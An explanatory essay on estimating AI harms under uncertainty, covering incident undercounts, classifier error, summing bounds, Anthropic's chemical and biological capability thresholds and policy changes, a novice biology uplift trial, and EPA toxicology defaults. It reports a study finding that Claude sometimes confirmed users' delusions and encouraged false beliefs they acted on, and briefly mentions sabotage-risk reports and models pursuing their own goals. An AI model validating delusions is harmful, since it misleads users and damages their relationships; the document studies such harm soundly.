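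To estimate the total, an analyst would need to know how often police use the software and how often it leads them to the wrong person. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches up to April 2023, but state and local police run most searches, and nobody has systematically counted theirs. Known searches outnumber documented cases by about 10,000 to one. Mengesha and colleagues therefore declined to classify the trend. An entry of "two cases" or "no clear increase" in a summary table would have hidden how little anyone knows.

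Their procedure for reading trends from a database also requires at least three full matches in each period. The self-harm search found only two full matches in the AI Incident Database for 2024, so the database alone could not show a trend under this rule. Mengesha and colleagues noted that the database counts moved in the same direction as their estimates, but this agreement is weak evidence because two general articles produced most of the increase.

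Investment scams that use fake AI-generated videos or voices are a harder case because there are several defensible minimums. In 2025, about 4,400 investment fraud complaints to the FBI mentioned AI, while about 62,000 complaints concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud, roughly one in 20, complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Multiplying the 62,000 complaints by 20 gives 1.24 million victims.

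This correction for under-reporting is valid in principle because complaints and victims are closely related units, unlike deaths and conversations. But it assumes that today's victims complain as often as those in the surveys did, and that all of these scams used AI. The highest figure is about 280 times the lowest. Mengesha and colleagues thought that harm was probably rising, but they left the overall trend unclassified because they could not tell whether harm was rising faster than attempted scams.

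### Harms that appear in fewer than one conversation in a thousand

Researchers with access to a company's conversations can look for harm directly, without waiting for news reports. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this with 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. Among other things, they looked for *reality distortion potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs about the world. This potential counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

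A small language model first screened out conversations unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A larger model then rated each one "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". For those rated moderate or severe, the researchers also checked for signs of *actualized* distortion, such as a user adopting the false belief and acting on it. Some users had ended relationships or sent hostile messages because of beliefs Claude had encouraged.

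The researchers found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations and actualized reality distortion in 0.048%, or about 720 of the 1.5 million. These percentages are low partly because they cover every kind of conversation. Software development made up about 40% of use, and fewer than 1% of those conversations had moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion in the study. For conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the share was about 8%.

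Sharma and colleagues say their estimates of actualized harm are likely a lower bound. They could see only one conversation at a time, so they would miss a user who acted on a false belief and never mentioned it to Claude again. Many people also do not realise they have been misled, and most users in the detected cases still held the false belief. The researchers found no cases of a related harm, in which users make moral judgements that do not reflect their own values, but they say this is not evidence that it never happens.

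Counting complaints would have missed even more, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential and to those in which the distortion had been actualized.

"Lower bound" here means that the true rate may be higher because the method can miss cases, not that the figure is the low end of a confidence interval. The 95% interval for actualized reality distortion, 0.045% to 0.052%, is narrow because the sample was large, but it accounts only for chance in which conversations were sampled. If the method missed half of all cases, the true rate would be about 0.096%, far outside the interval. A larger sample would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

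### Missed cases and false alarms

The screening step is one known source of missed cases. In a check on 5,000 conversations, the screener discarded 11.7% of those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion the study measured. If it discarded cases of severe reality distortion at the same rate, the true figure would be about 0.086% rather than 0.076%.

That correction is rough because the check used conversations that users had chosen to rate. The screener discarded 78% of those, compared with 93% of the conversations in the main study, so the loss rate could be different in ordinary traffic. Still, an error of this size would not change anyone's view of the problem.

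False positives can have a much larger effect on rare harms. Suppose a harm occurs in 0.05% of conversations, and a classifier finds every real case but wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. In a million conversations, it flags 500 real cases and about 500 false ones. The measured rate is about 0.1%, twice the true rate, even though the classifier is correct on 99.95% of harmless conversations.

In general, if *p* is the true rate, *s* is the share of real cases that a classifier finds, and *f* is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags, then

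measured rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

For a rare harm, 1 − *p* is almost 1, so nearly all of *f* is added to the measured rate. If the true rate is 0.05%, a classifier that misses half of the real cases still produces the correct rate if it wrongly flags one in 4,000 harmless conversations. If it wrongly flags more than that, the estimate is too high.

OpenAI raised this problem in a footnote about measuring rare conversations in general. To find a useful share of the risky conversations, it has to accept some false alarms, much as an accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company did not say how many false alarms its estimates contain, so the 0.15% cannot safely be treated as a lower or an upper bound.

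The Claude study has only weak evidence on false positives. Sharma and colleagues adjusted the model's instructions for detecting actualized harm until its labels matched their judgement on a handful of real cases. They argued that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many obvious mistakes while they searched for those cases. That makes a very high false-positive rate unlikely, but the researchers could easily have missed a rate high enough to account for, say, a third of the detected cases. The screening step reduces false positives by removing most harmless conversations before the larger model can misclassify them, but the researchers did not measure the size of this reduction.

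Even errors that are equally likely in both directions can inflate the count of a rare category. The model's severity ratings matched a human's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. Suppose there are 1,000 severe conversations and 6,000 moderate ones, and the model mistakes 10% of each group for the other. The severe count would lose 100 conversations and gain 600, rising from 1,000 to 1,500.

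Sharma and colleagues are probably right that their figure for actualized harm is too low, because people can act on a false belief in many ways that a single conversation would not show. But that conclusion rests on a judgement about which error is larger. A recorded minimum, such as the ten successful housing appeals, doesn't depend on that kind of judgement because someone has checked each case.

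### Why adding lower bounds understates a total

Many population estimates combine smaller ones, such as figures for different months, countries or products. If an analyst uses the lower bound for each part, the total can be far lower than any reasonable lower bound for the whole.

Suppose that 100 towns each estimate how many residents a faulty AI system harmed. Each estimate has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, its errors follow a normal distribution, and they are independent of those in the other towns. For a normal distribution, there is a 5% chance that the true value lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. Each town's 5% lower bound is therefore

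10 − 1.645 × 3 ≈ 5.07,

and the 100 lower bounds add up to about 507.

The lower bound for the total is different. The mean of the total is 100 × 10 = 1,000. For independent errors, variances add, so the variance of the total is 100 × 3² = 900 and its standard deviation is 30. The 5% lower bound is

1,000 − 1.645 × 30 ≈ 951.

The sum of the separate bounds is lower by 444 people. Each town's true number has a 5% chance of being below its own bound, but a total as low as 507 would require nearly all the towns to have unusually low numbers at once. That total is more than 16 standard deviations below the mean, so it has effectively no chance of occurring. An official who adds the 100 lower bounds may think the result has a 5% chance of being too high, but it is almost certainly too low by hundreds.

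Adding upper bounds causes the opposite mistake, an overestimate. The towns' 95% upper bounds sum to about 1,493, while the upper bound for the total is about 1,049.

The discrepancy depends on the errors being at least partly independent, so that high values in some towns offset low values in others. If the errors are perfectly correlated, an unusually low number in one town means unusually low numbers in all of them. No errors cancel, so the standard deviations add instead of the variances. The total then has a standard deviation of 100 × 3 = 300, and its 5% lower bound is 1,000 − 1.645 × 300, or about 507, which equals the sum of the separate bounds.

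Real estimates often fall somewhere in between. If every pair of towns has the same correlation *ρ*, the variance of the total is 900 × (1 + 99*ρ*):

| Correlation between errors | 5% lower bound of the total | Sum of the 100 lower bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 951 | 507 |
| 0.1 | 837 | 507 |
| 0.5 | 649 | 507 |
| 1 | 507 | 507 |

Recorded minimums differ from these statistical bounds. If each of the 100 towns has confirmed five cases, there are at least 500 cases in total, whatever the correlation. The sum is a valid minimum, but it may be a very poor estimate because it omits each town's unconfirmed cases.

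Low figures also compound when an analyst multiplies them. The self-harm calculation uses five main inputs: worldwide users, the US share, ChatGPT's share of the market, the rate of relevant conversations and the share of bad responses. If the analyst chose a value for each input that lowered the result by 20%, the final figure would be about a third of the best estimate. Sharma and colleagues made one such choice when they illustrated the scale of the problem. They assumed that a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, which they called conservative given ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, and multiplied that number by 0.076% to get 76,000 conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential. If both numbers are too low, the 76,000 figure is too low by a larger proportion than either of them.

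Whether errors cancel depends on where they come from. The self-harm estimate adds up 24 months, using the same 0.15% rate for each. If the true rate is 0.3%, all 24 figures are half what they should be, and adding more months won't make the errors cancel. Because the months share the same error, adding their lower bounds would give a nearly correct lower bound for the total.

An error shared by both years' estimates can distort each year's total but cancel out when the years are compared. Doubling the 0.15% would double the estimated conversations and the estimated bad responses in both years, leaving harm per conversation unchanged. The simulation by Mengesha and colleagues drew the four estimates independently, so it did not account for this cancellation. The fall in harm per conversation depends almost entirely on the assumed shares of bad responses, which come from OpenAI's tests of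 its own models. Mengesha and colleagues applied those shares to every other chatbot too, although ChatGPT's share of use was falling. If the other chatbots improved less than ChatGPT, harm per conversation fell less than estimated.

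## How AI developers treat inconclusive tests of dangerous capability

Estimates of fraud or self-harm can start from recorded cases. But developers do not want to wait for cases of the harms they fear most, such as an attack with a biological weapon made with an AI model's help. They test whether a model has the abilities such an attack would need, then decide which safeguards the model requires.

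### From a test score to a risk judgment

Anthropic uses two thresholds for the danger that a model could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon with that potential.

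Nobody can safely test either ability directly, so Anthropic uses substitutes. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, describes automated tests of biological knowledge and design, sessions in which experts rated how much the model helped them, and an exercise in which biologists and AI specialists spent 16 hours on defences against engineered pathogens. Staff then judged from the combined results whether the model had crossed each threshold.

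Staff have to infer what the model can do from what it did in the tests, and they tend to underestimate it. They also have to infer what people could achieve with the model's help, which a good test score can easily lead them to overestimate.

### Why a failed test sets only a minimum

Passing a test shows that a model can do the task, but a model may fail either because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring it out. A low score is therefore a lower bound on capability, and how far it falls below the model's actual capability depends on the testers' effort.

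The number of attempts alone can greatly affect a test's result. If a model solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while one who allows ten and keeps the best will record a success about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes includes an October 2024 admission that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities, but began tracking such gaps.

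Testers can also give a model too small a budget. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, examines a biological design task on which Anthropic compared the model with skilled people. The people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes), which cost about $50. The review estimates that the people had two to ten times the resources, and recommends that Anthropic publish how the score changes with a larger budget. If the score stopped rising, readers would have more reason to treat it as the model's real limit.

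Refusals can lower scores too, because a model trained to avoid dangerous subjects may decline a question it could answer. Anthropic therefore ran many of its tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without that training. Even this version refused or did poorly on a small fraction of the tasks, though the company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

A high score can also overstate the danger because experts often write test questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI models raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, so it is somewhat larger than the ratio between those percentages. These beginners used AI themselves, but they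 worked at a computer, and laboratory work also takes manual skill.

### Nine successes among 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI would help beginners in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the leading ones of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

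Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. They received safety training but no technical guidance, and the staff who assessed their work did not know who had used AI. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks.

Only nine people did so: four with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, where 1 would mean that AI made no difference. The researchers later used a statistical model to combine evidence from all five tasks, which gave higher estimates:

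| Estimate | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three central tasks, observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Three central tasks, combined model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, combined model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

People could draw three conclusions from the main result, and they are easy to confuse.

The statement "There was no significant difference" is correct. It means the result would not be surprising if AI had no effect. The paper's one-sided P value is 0.759, so if AI had no effect, about three in four such trials would produce a result at least this favourable to AI.

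The trial cannot support the much stronger claim that AI had no effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved far harder than they expected. So few people finished that a few more could have changed the result. If seven people with AI had finished instead of four, the risk ratio would have been 1.38.

Hong and colleagues calculated how likely a trial of this size was to detect a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

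A reader can say "the trial does not exclude a benefit of this size" only after naming a size and comparing it with the interval. If the rate without AI is really 6.6%, the upper end of the interval corresponds to about 17% with AI, or about 172 of 1,000 such beginners finishing instead of 66. The trial is therefore compatible with AI more than doubling the number of people who succeed, but it counts strongly against a tenfold increase under these conditions.

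As with the housing figures, which end of the interval is conservative depends on the claim. According to the paper's summary, the models "did not substantially increase novice completion". That describes the observed rates fairly, but it would be too strong as an assurance that AI adds little danger, because the interval extends up to 2.62.

The rest of the evidence suggests a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers monitored, more people reached the step with AI than without it. On the task where AI seemed to help most, 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without. The combined model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical task. The researchers chose that analysis after the trial because successes were rare, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but the data still suggest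 that AI probably helps a little rather than having no effect.

The trial may also overstate or understate the risk of real misuse. Participants had a working laboratory and did not need to obtain materials or join the steps into one project, so their success rates could exceed what a beginner would achieve alone. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model an image of their work, so more skilled users might have gained more. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and tools have improved since.

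### Safeguards without a finding

In May 2025, the month before that trial began, Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4 without such results. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in 2023, linked levels of capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The policy required the third level, ASL-3, for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction.

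The previous model was far enough below that threshold to need only ASL-2. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the substitute tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that the model needed ASL-3 but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. The safeguards included filters that monitor conversations and block certain biological information, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

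Anthropic acted as if Opus 4 might have crossed the threshold, but never reported that it had. It also left open a return to ASL-2 if further study showed that the earlier safeguards were enough.

Anthropic also acted early because it wanted the protections ready before a model definitely needed them, and it expected to improve them through use. But it determined that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4.

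Precaution of this kind inconveniences people who mean no harm. Claude Fable 5, a later model, switched to a weaker model when its filters flagged a biology question, and some of those questions were about laboratory results or symptoms. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that had cut such switches by about 85% in testing. The company removed most of this inconvenience without first settling whether its models had crossed the threshold.

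### Why precaution persuaded so few others

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold, besides triggering its own safeguards, would provide evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. When it replaced the policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that this had mostly not happened.

Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials could in principle settle the question, but more powerful models were available by the time they finished. For example, the trial by Hong and colleagues began with models from the Opus 4 series and ended in August 2025. The paper appeared the following February, when Anthropic was already reporting on the risks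 of Opus 4.6.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has crossed a dangerous threshold. That may be ample reason to turn on filters it has already built. It is a much weaker reason for a government to restrict every developer, and a competitor could reply that the model has probably not crossed the threshold. The company and its critics can agree on the 30% and still disagree about what to do, because the company applies a precautionary standard and its critics apply an evidentiary one.

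Comparing developers' written thresholds would miss this difference. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. But two companies with identical thresholds would treat the model in this example differently if one required safeguards whenever it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, and the other required them only once it had confirmed that the model had.

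Once a company has applied safeguards as a precaution, it has less need to find out whether they were necessary. Anthropic acknowledges that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant protections are already in place. More than a year after the Opus 4 decision, the company still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passed CB-1, and wrote that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as doing so. This approach saves effort and protects the public if the safeguards work, but leaves outsiders without the finding that might have persuaded them.

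Besides weak evidence, Anthropic blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards at higher levels that a single company might be unable to build. Better tests alone might therefore not have produced the response it wanted.

### What version 3.0 changed

Earlier versions of the policy implied that Anthropic would pause development or release if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old commitment was conditional, since the company could have lowered its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections.

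Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological risks, but some stronger measures, including security against the most capable attackers, are now only recommendations. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may set the pace.

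The industry recommendations would put the burden of proof on developers. A developer whose model reaches the CB-1 threshold should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Finding no significant difference in tests would not be enough, because the developer would have to show that a dangerous effect was unlikely. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally and unconditionally.

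The company also promised to publish a list of safety goals, against which it would grade itself, and Risk Reports every three to six months that would assess the overall danger and give its reasons for continuing. The reports could show the range of the evidence, which is lost when a company says only that a model is above or below a threshold. Some of the reports require outside review, but Williams and Freund note that this applies only under narrow conditions and that the system still relies largely on the company's own account.

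They also describe how the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to settle doubts in favor of a lower risk level. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have forced the company to build very costly safeguards or stop. Removing the pause weakens that incentive, because the company can now report a high risk without halting its work, but such a report may also have less effect. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to think that openness about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

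Anthropic had already found a way to avoid relying entirely on one doubtful judgment. Under its old policy, if a model could automate enough AI research, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. In February 2026, shortly before version 3.0 of the policy, the company judged that Opus 4.6 was below that threshold but said that ruling out the capability was becoming harder and more subjective, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

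### The judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

The CB-2 threshold changed during 2026. In version 3.0, it covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups make weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had raised the required ability, so that a model had to be able to substitute for a scarce specialist. It had also lowered the required damage to consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic said the revision tracked the danger more closely, but it means that "below CB-2" in February is not the same finding as "below CB-2" in November.

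For Mythos 5.1, the judgment depended heavily on a few people's opinions. Of three chemistry experts, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while the third scored it 0. Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2 because its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgment was poor, and it tended to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic still restricted access to some advanced biology capabilities. The outside review agreed that the model was probably below the threshold, but objected that the expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten people and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

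In November 2026 Anthropic released the model's successor in two forms, which share the same underlying model according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that judgment and quoted some of the evidence. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still exaggerated how new its ideas were.

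The feasibility scores are good evidence that the model could not yet replace a leading specialist. They are also partly a lower bound, because the teams had operational problems that may have come from the surrounding software rather than the model.

Mowshowitz objects to the method. Each model does somewhat better than the last, and each time Anthropic decides that the increase is not enough, without having made clear what result would be enough. He expects that someone will one day find a way around the models' weaknesses and produce a sudden jump in what they can do. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance," he wrote.

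His point about the missing number is hard to answer. If nobody has said beforehand what would count as crossing the threshold, staff can find a reason to call almost any result inconclusive, even if they are trying to be fair. A single pass mark would not solve this, because Anthropic has found that models can pass a test without being clearly dangerous. The company could instead state before testing which combination of results would change its judgment, such as a feasibility score of 6 from most experts. An outside assessor with access to the unpublished data could then check whether the company had followed that rule.

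## How toxicology fills gaps in the evidence

Anthropic did not say in advance which test results would put a model over its threshold. Toxicologists face a similar problem because they must often set exposure limits for people using data from a few groups of rats that received much larger doses. But they follow written rules for what to assume when evidence is missing. Most of the rules used by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lean towards protecting the exposed person. One important assumption, which is not in the agency's guidelines, leans towards treating the chemical as safe.

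### From a rat study to a safe dose

Suppose a laboratory feeds a solvent to groups of rats at several doses and checks them for liver damage. The traditional method starts from the highest dose at which the researchers detected no harm, called the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL).

A dose at the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) can still cause harm. If none of ten rats shows damage, the rate of damage at that dose could be as high as 31%, since at that rate all ten would show no damage about one time in 40 (0.69¹⁰). If none of 50 rats shows damage, the rate could be as high as about 7%. According to EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012), simulations and re-analyses of real studies put the average response at a NOAEL about 5% to 20% above that of unexposed animals.

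The method also tends to set more lenient limits when studies are small, because a small study is more likely to miss harm and so produce a higher NOAEL. The NOAEL has to be one of the doses tested, so it depends on which doses the laboratory chose.

In 1984 Kenny Crump proposed an alternative, the benchmark dose, which EPA now prefers when the data allow it:

1. The assessor chooses a small but measurable response, often an extra risk of 10%. Extra risk is the share of otherwise unaffected animals that the dose harms. If 10% of unexposed rats have liver damage anyway, an extra risk of 10% means that 19% have it.
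2. The assessor fits a curve to the results from all the doses.
3. The benchmark dose is the dose at which the curve reaches the chosen response.
4. The assessor calculates a lower confidence limit for that dose, usually at the 95% level.
5. The assessor divides the lower limit by uncertainty factors to get a safe dose for people, which EPA calls a reference dose.

With this method, a small study gives a wider interval and a lower starting point, so weak evidence makes the limit stricter. But the benchmark method isn't always stricter than the older method, which uses the NOAEL. In a large set of studies on developing animals, the NOAEL was on average about equal to the lower confidence limit for a 5% response when researchers measured the share of each litter affected.

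The uncertainty factors cover differences that the rat study could not measure. One factor, usually 10, allows for people being more sensitive than rats, and another factor of 10 for some people being more sensitive than others. EPA can reduce either factor to 3 or 1 if it has better information, and it can add more factors if, for example, the study was too short or every dose caused harm.

EPA suggests thinking of the benchmark dose as a range rather than a fixed number. Suppose the solvent's benchmark dose is 8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, with an interval from 5 to 12. The assessor starts from 5 and applies two factors of 10:

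5 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.05 mg/kg per day.

For a 70-kilogram adult, the limit is 3.5 milligrams a day. It is 160 times lower than the benchmark dose and 240 times lower than the upper end of the interval, mostly because of the uncertainty factors. If the assessor had started from 8 instead of 5, the limit would only have risen from 0.05 to 0.08 milligrams per kilogram a day.

### A low dose means a high hazard

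The 5 milligrams in this example is a lower bound on the dose that causes harm. A chemical is more dangerous when it takes less of it to cause harm, so a lower bound on the harmful dose is an upper bound on the hazard. An assessor who assumes that 5 milligrams causes the damage treats the solvent as 2.4 times as potent as one who assumes that it takes 12.

Anyone who cites toxicology to justify recording an AI harm at its minimum has reversed what toxicologists do. In the housing-benefit case, the toxicologist's 5 corresponds to the safety officer's 1,000 victims, not the auditor's ten.

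EPA uses the lower limit to set safe doses, but recommends central estimates for comparing chemicals. Suppose a second solvent also has a benchmark dose of 8, but a smaller study gives it a lower limit of 2. Ranking the solvents by their lower limits makes the second look 2.5 times as dangerous as the first, although their best estimates are the same and only the quality of the studies differs.

### Defaults that protect health

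For most kinds of harm, toxicologists have assumed that a low enough dose does nothing. They have been less willing to assume this for cancer, because in theory a single mutation could start a tumour. EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) therefore default to a straight line, drawn from the lowest doses the data can support down to zero extra risk at zero dose. Assessors use another curve only if the agency understands how a chemical causes cancer well enough to justify it.

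This default can affect a risk estimate more than the data do. Suppose 5 milligrams of the solvent causes tumours in an extra 10% of animals. If risk rises in a straight line with dose, 0.05 milligrams would cause one extra cancer per 1,000 people. If it rises with the square of the dose, 0.05 milligrams would cause one per 100,000. Both curves give the same risk at 5 milligrams, but they differ by a factor of 100 at the dose people receive, where the risk is too small for an ordinary animal study to detect.

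EPA says its primary goal is to protect human health, so its defaults "should be health protective" and its estimates are "more likely to overstate than understate" the danger. It also assumes, unless there is good evidence otherwise, that a chemical that causes tumours in animals can cause them in people. But some defaults are meant to be neutral. EPA converts doses between species using body weight raised to the power of ¾, which it describes as an unbiased estimate rather than a conservative one.

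The US National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), a review that EPA commissioned, lists the agency's rules for interpreting studies that find no extra cancer. Such a finding in a group of exposed people is not enough on its own to conclude that a chemical is safe. But EPA can conclude that a chemical is unlikely to cause cancer in people if well-conducted studies in at least two suitable animal species find no extra cancer and no other evidence points to a danger. EPA gives chemicals with too little evidence a separate label, "inadequate information to assess carcinogenic potential". Unlike the AI Incident Tracker, EPA therefore separates a lack of evidence from evidence of no harm.

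Specialists disagree about how easily new data should displace a default. Wilson (1998), in *Default and Inference Options*, wrote that some risk analysts wanted policymakers to set protective defaults that only substantial evidence could replace, while others wanted scientists to choose defaults by consensus. In its 2005 guidelines, EPA made defaults less central by telling assessors to examine all the relevant data first and use a default only to fill a gap.

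The National Research Council worried that this would reopen old arguments with every new chemical and cause long delays. It recommended keeping a default unless an alternative was "clearly superior". One committee member objected to contrasting defaults with data, since decades of research support many of the defaults. For example, the assumption that tumours in rodents are relevant to people is based on comparisons across many chemicals, so it may be better supported than a new theory about a single chemical.

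### How untested chemicals come to count as zero

EPA generally does not estimate a cancer risk for a chemical it labels "inadequate information." The label is an honest description of the evidence, but it means there is no risk estimate to add to a total or compare with a limit.

Something similar happens with other kinds of harm. Each additional gap in the evidence increases the combined uncertainty factor and lowers the safe dose, but EPA does not let the combined factor exceed 3,000. If the gaps call for a larger one, it sets no reference dose at all. For a solvent with a starting point of 5 milligrams, the limits might be:

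| Gaps that the factors cover | Combined factor | Limit (mg/kg per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Rats to people, and differences between people | 100 | 0.05 |
| The same, and the study was too short | 1,000 | 0.005 |
| The same, and some important tests are missing | 3,000 | 0.0017 |
| The same, and every tested dose caused harm | Above 3,000 | None |

The cap makes scientific sense, because a limit based on so many guesses would mean little. But under the cap, protection increases as the evidence gets worse, then disappears when the evidence is worst.

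The National Research Council called assumptions of this kind "missing" defaults because EPA relies on them without stating them in its guidelines. With a few exceptions, such as compounds resembling dioxin, poorly studied chemicals are "treated as though they pose no risk that should be subject to regulation". The council's criticism of EPA's programmes for air, drinking water and hazardous-waste sites was that a chemical without a risk estimate often has no influence on a decision, whether or not staff consider it safe.

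The vast majority of chemicals in production in 2009 lacked at least one of the standard toxicity values. Suppose a waste site contains 40 chemicals and toxicologists have good data on only eight. The official risk for the site is then mostly the risk from those eight. Or suppose a factory replaces a solvent known to cause cancer with one that nobody has tested. The calculated cancer risk falls to zero, although the workers may be in more danger than before.

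Other missing defaults lower the estimates. EPA's standard methods left out any cancer caused by exposure before birth. They also treated all adults as equally susceptible to carcinogens whose risk rises in a straight line with dose. An assessment could therefore follow every protective rule in the guidelines and still understate the risk.

The council proposed replacing the zero with an estimate based on what is known about other chemicals. An assessor would start with the range of potencies among tested chemicals, including the share with no effect, then narrow it using the untested chemical's structure and any short-term test results. For example, if 70 of 100 similar chemicals cause no cancer and the other 30 cause an average of two cases per 10,000 people, the expected risk from the untested chemical is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 cases per 10,000, which is above zero but below the worst case.

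The method could overestimate the danger if laboratories had mostly tested chemicals that already looked suspicious. The council also thought a full version would take 10 to 20 years, because for many kinds of harm, such as damage to the developing brain, too few chemicals had been tested to provide a range.

In 2016, Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals. Under the original 1976 law, a company could usually start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying EPA unless the agency intervened. The amended law required EPA to decide on each new chemical before production could start, and to restrict any that it lacked the information to evaluate. Under a rule EPA issued in 2017, if the agency considers a chemical already on the market and cannot gather enough information to call it low priority, the chemical becomes high priority and must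 go through a full risk evaluation.

Both changes replace the old assumption with a protective one, but only for chemicals that EPA reviews. Under the new law, the agency has evaluated only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of chemicals that were already on the market. The air, water and waste-site programmes that the council criticized operate mainly under other laws, so a chemical without a toxicity value can still be missing from their totals.

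### When cautious assumptions multiply

Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), argued that protective defaults could make the public less safe. They pointed out that estimating cancer risk takes many steps, and that EPA tended to choose a high value at each one. If an assessor multiplies five independent factors and uses twice the expected value for each, the result is 32 times the expected risk. Each choice may look reasonable, but someone who sees only the final number can't tell how much caution went into it.

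In their examples, EPA often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, and it estimated the greatest individual risk as if somebody spent an entire life outdoors at the most polluted spot. It counted benign tumours in animals along with malignant ones and used results from the most sensitive strain. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried just two values for each of three factors, and the highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

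Nichols and Zeckhauser were mainly concerned that regulators overestimate the risks of some chemicals more than others. If every estimate were too high by the same proportion, regulators could still rank the dangers correctly. But suppose substance A causes 20 cancers a year and substance B causes ten. If an agency overestimates A by a factor of two and B by a factor of ten, its figures are 40 and 100. It then restricts B, and if manufacturers switch to A, the number of cancers doubles.

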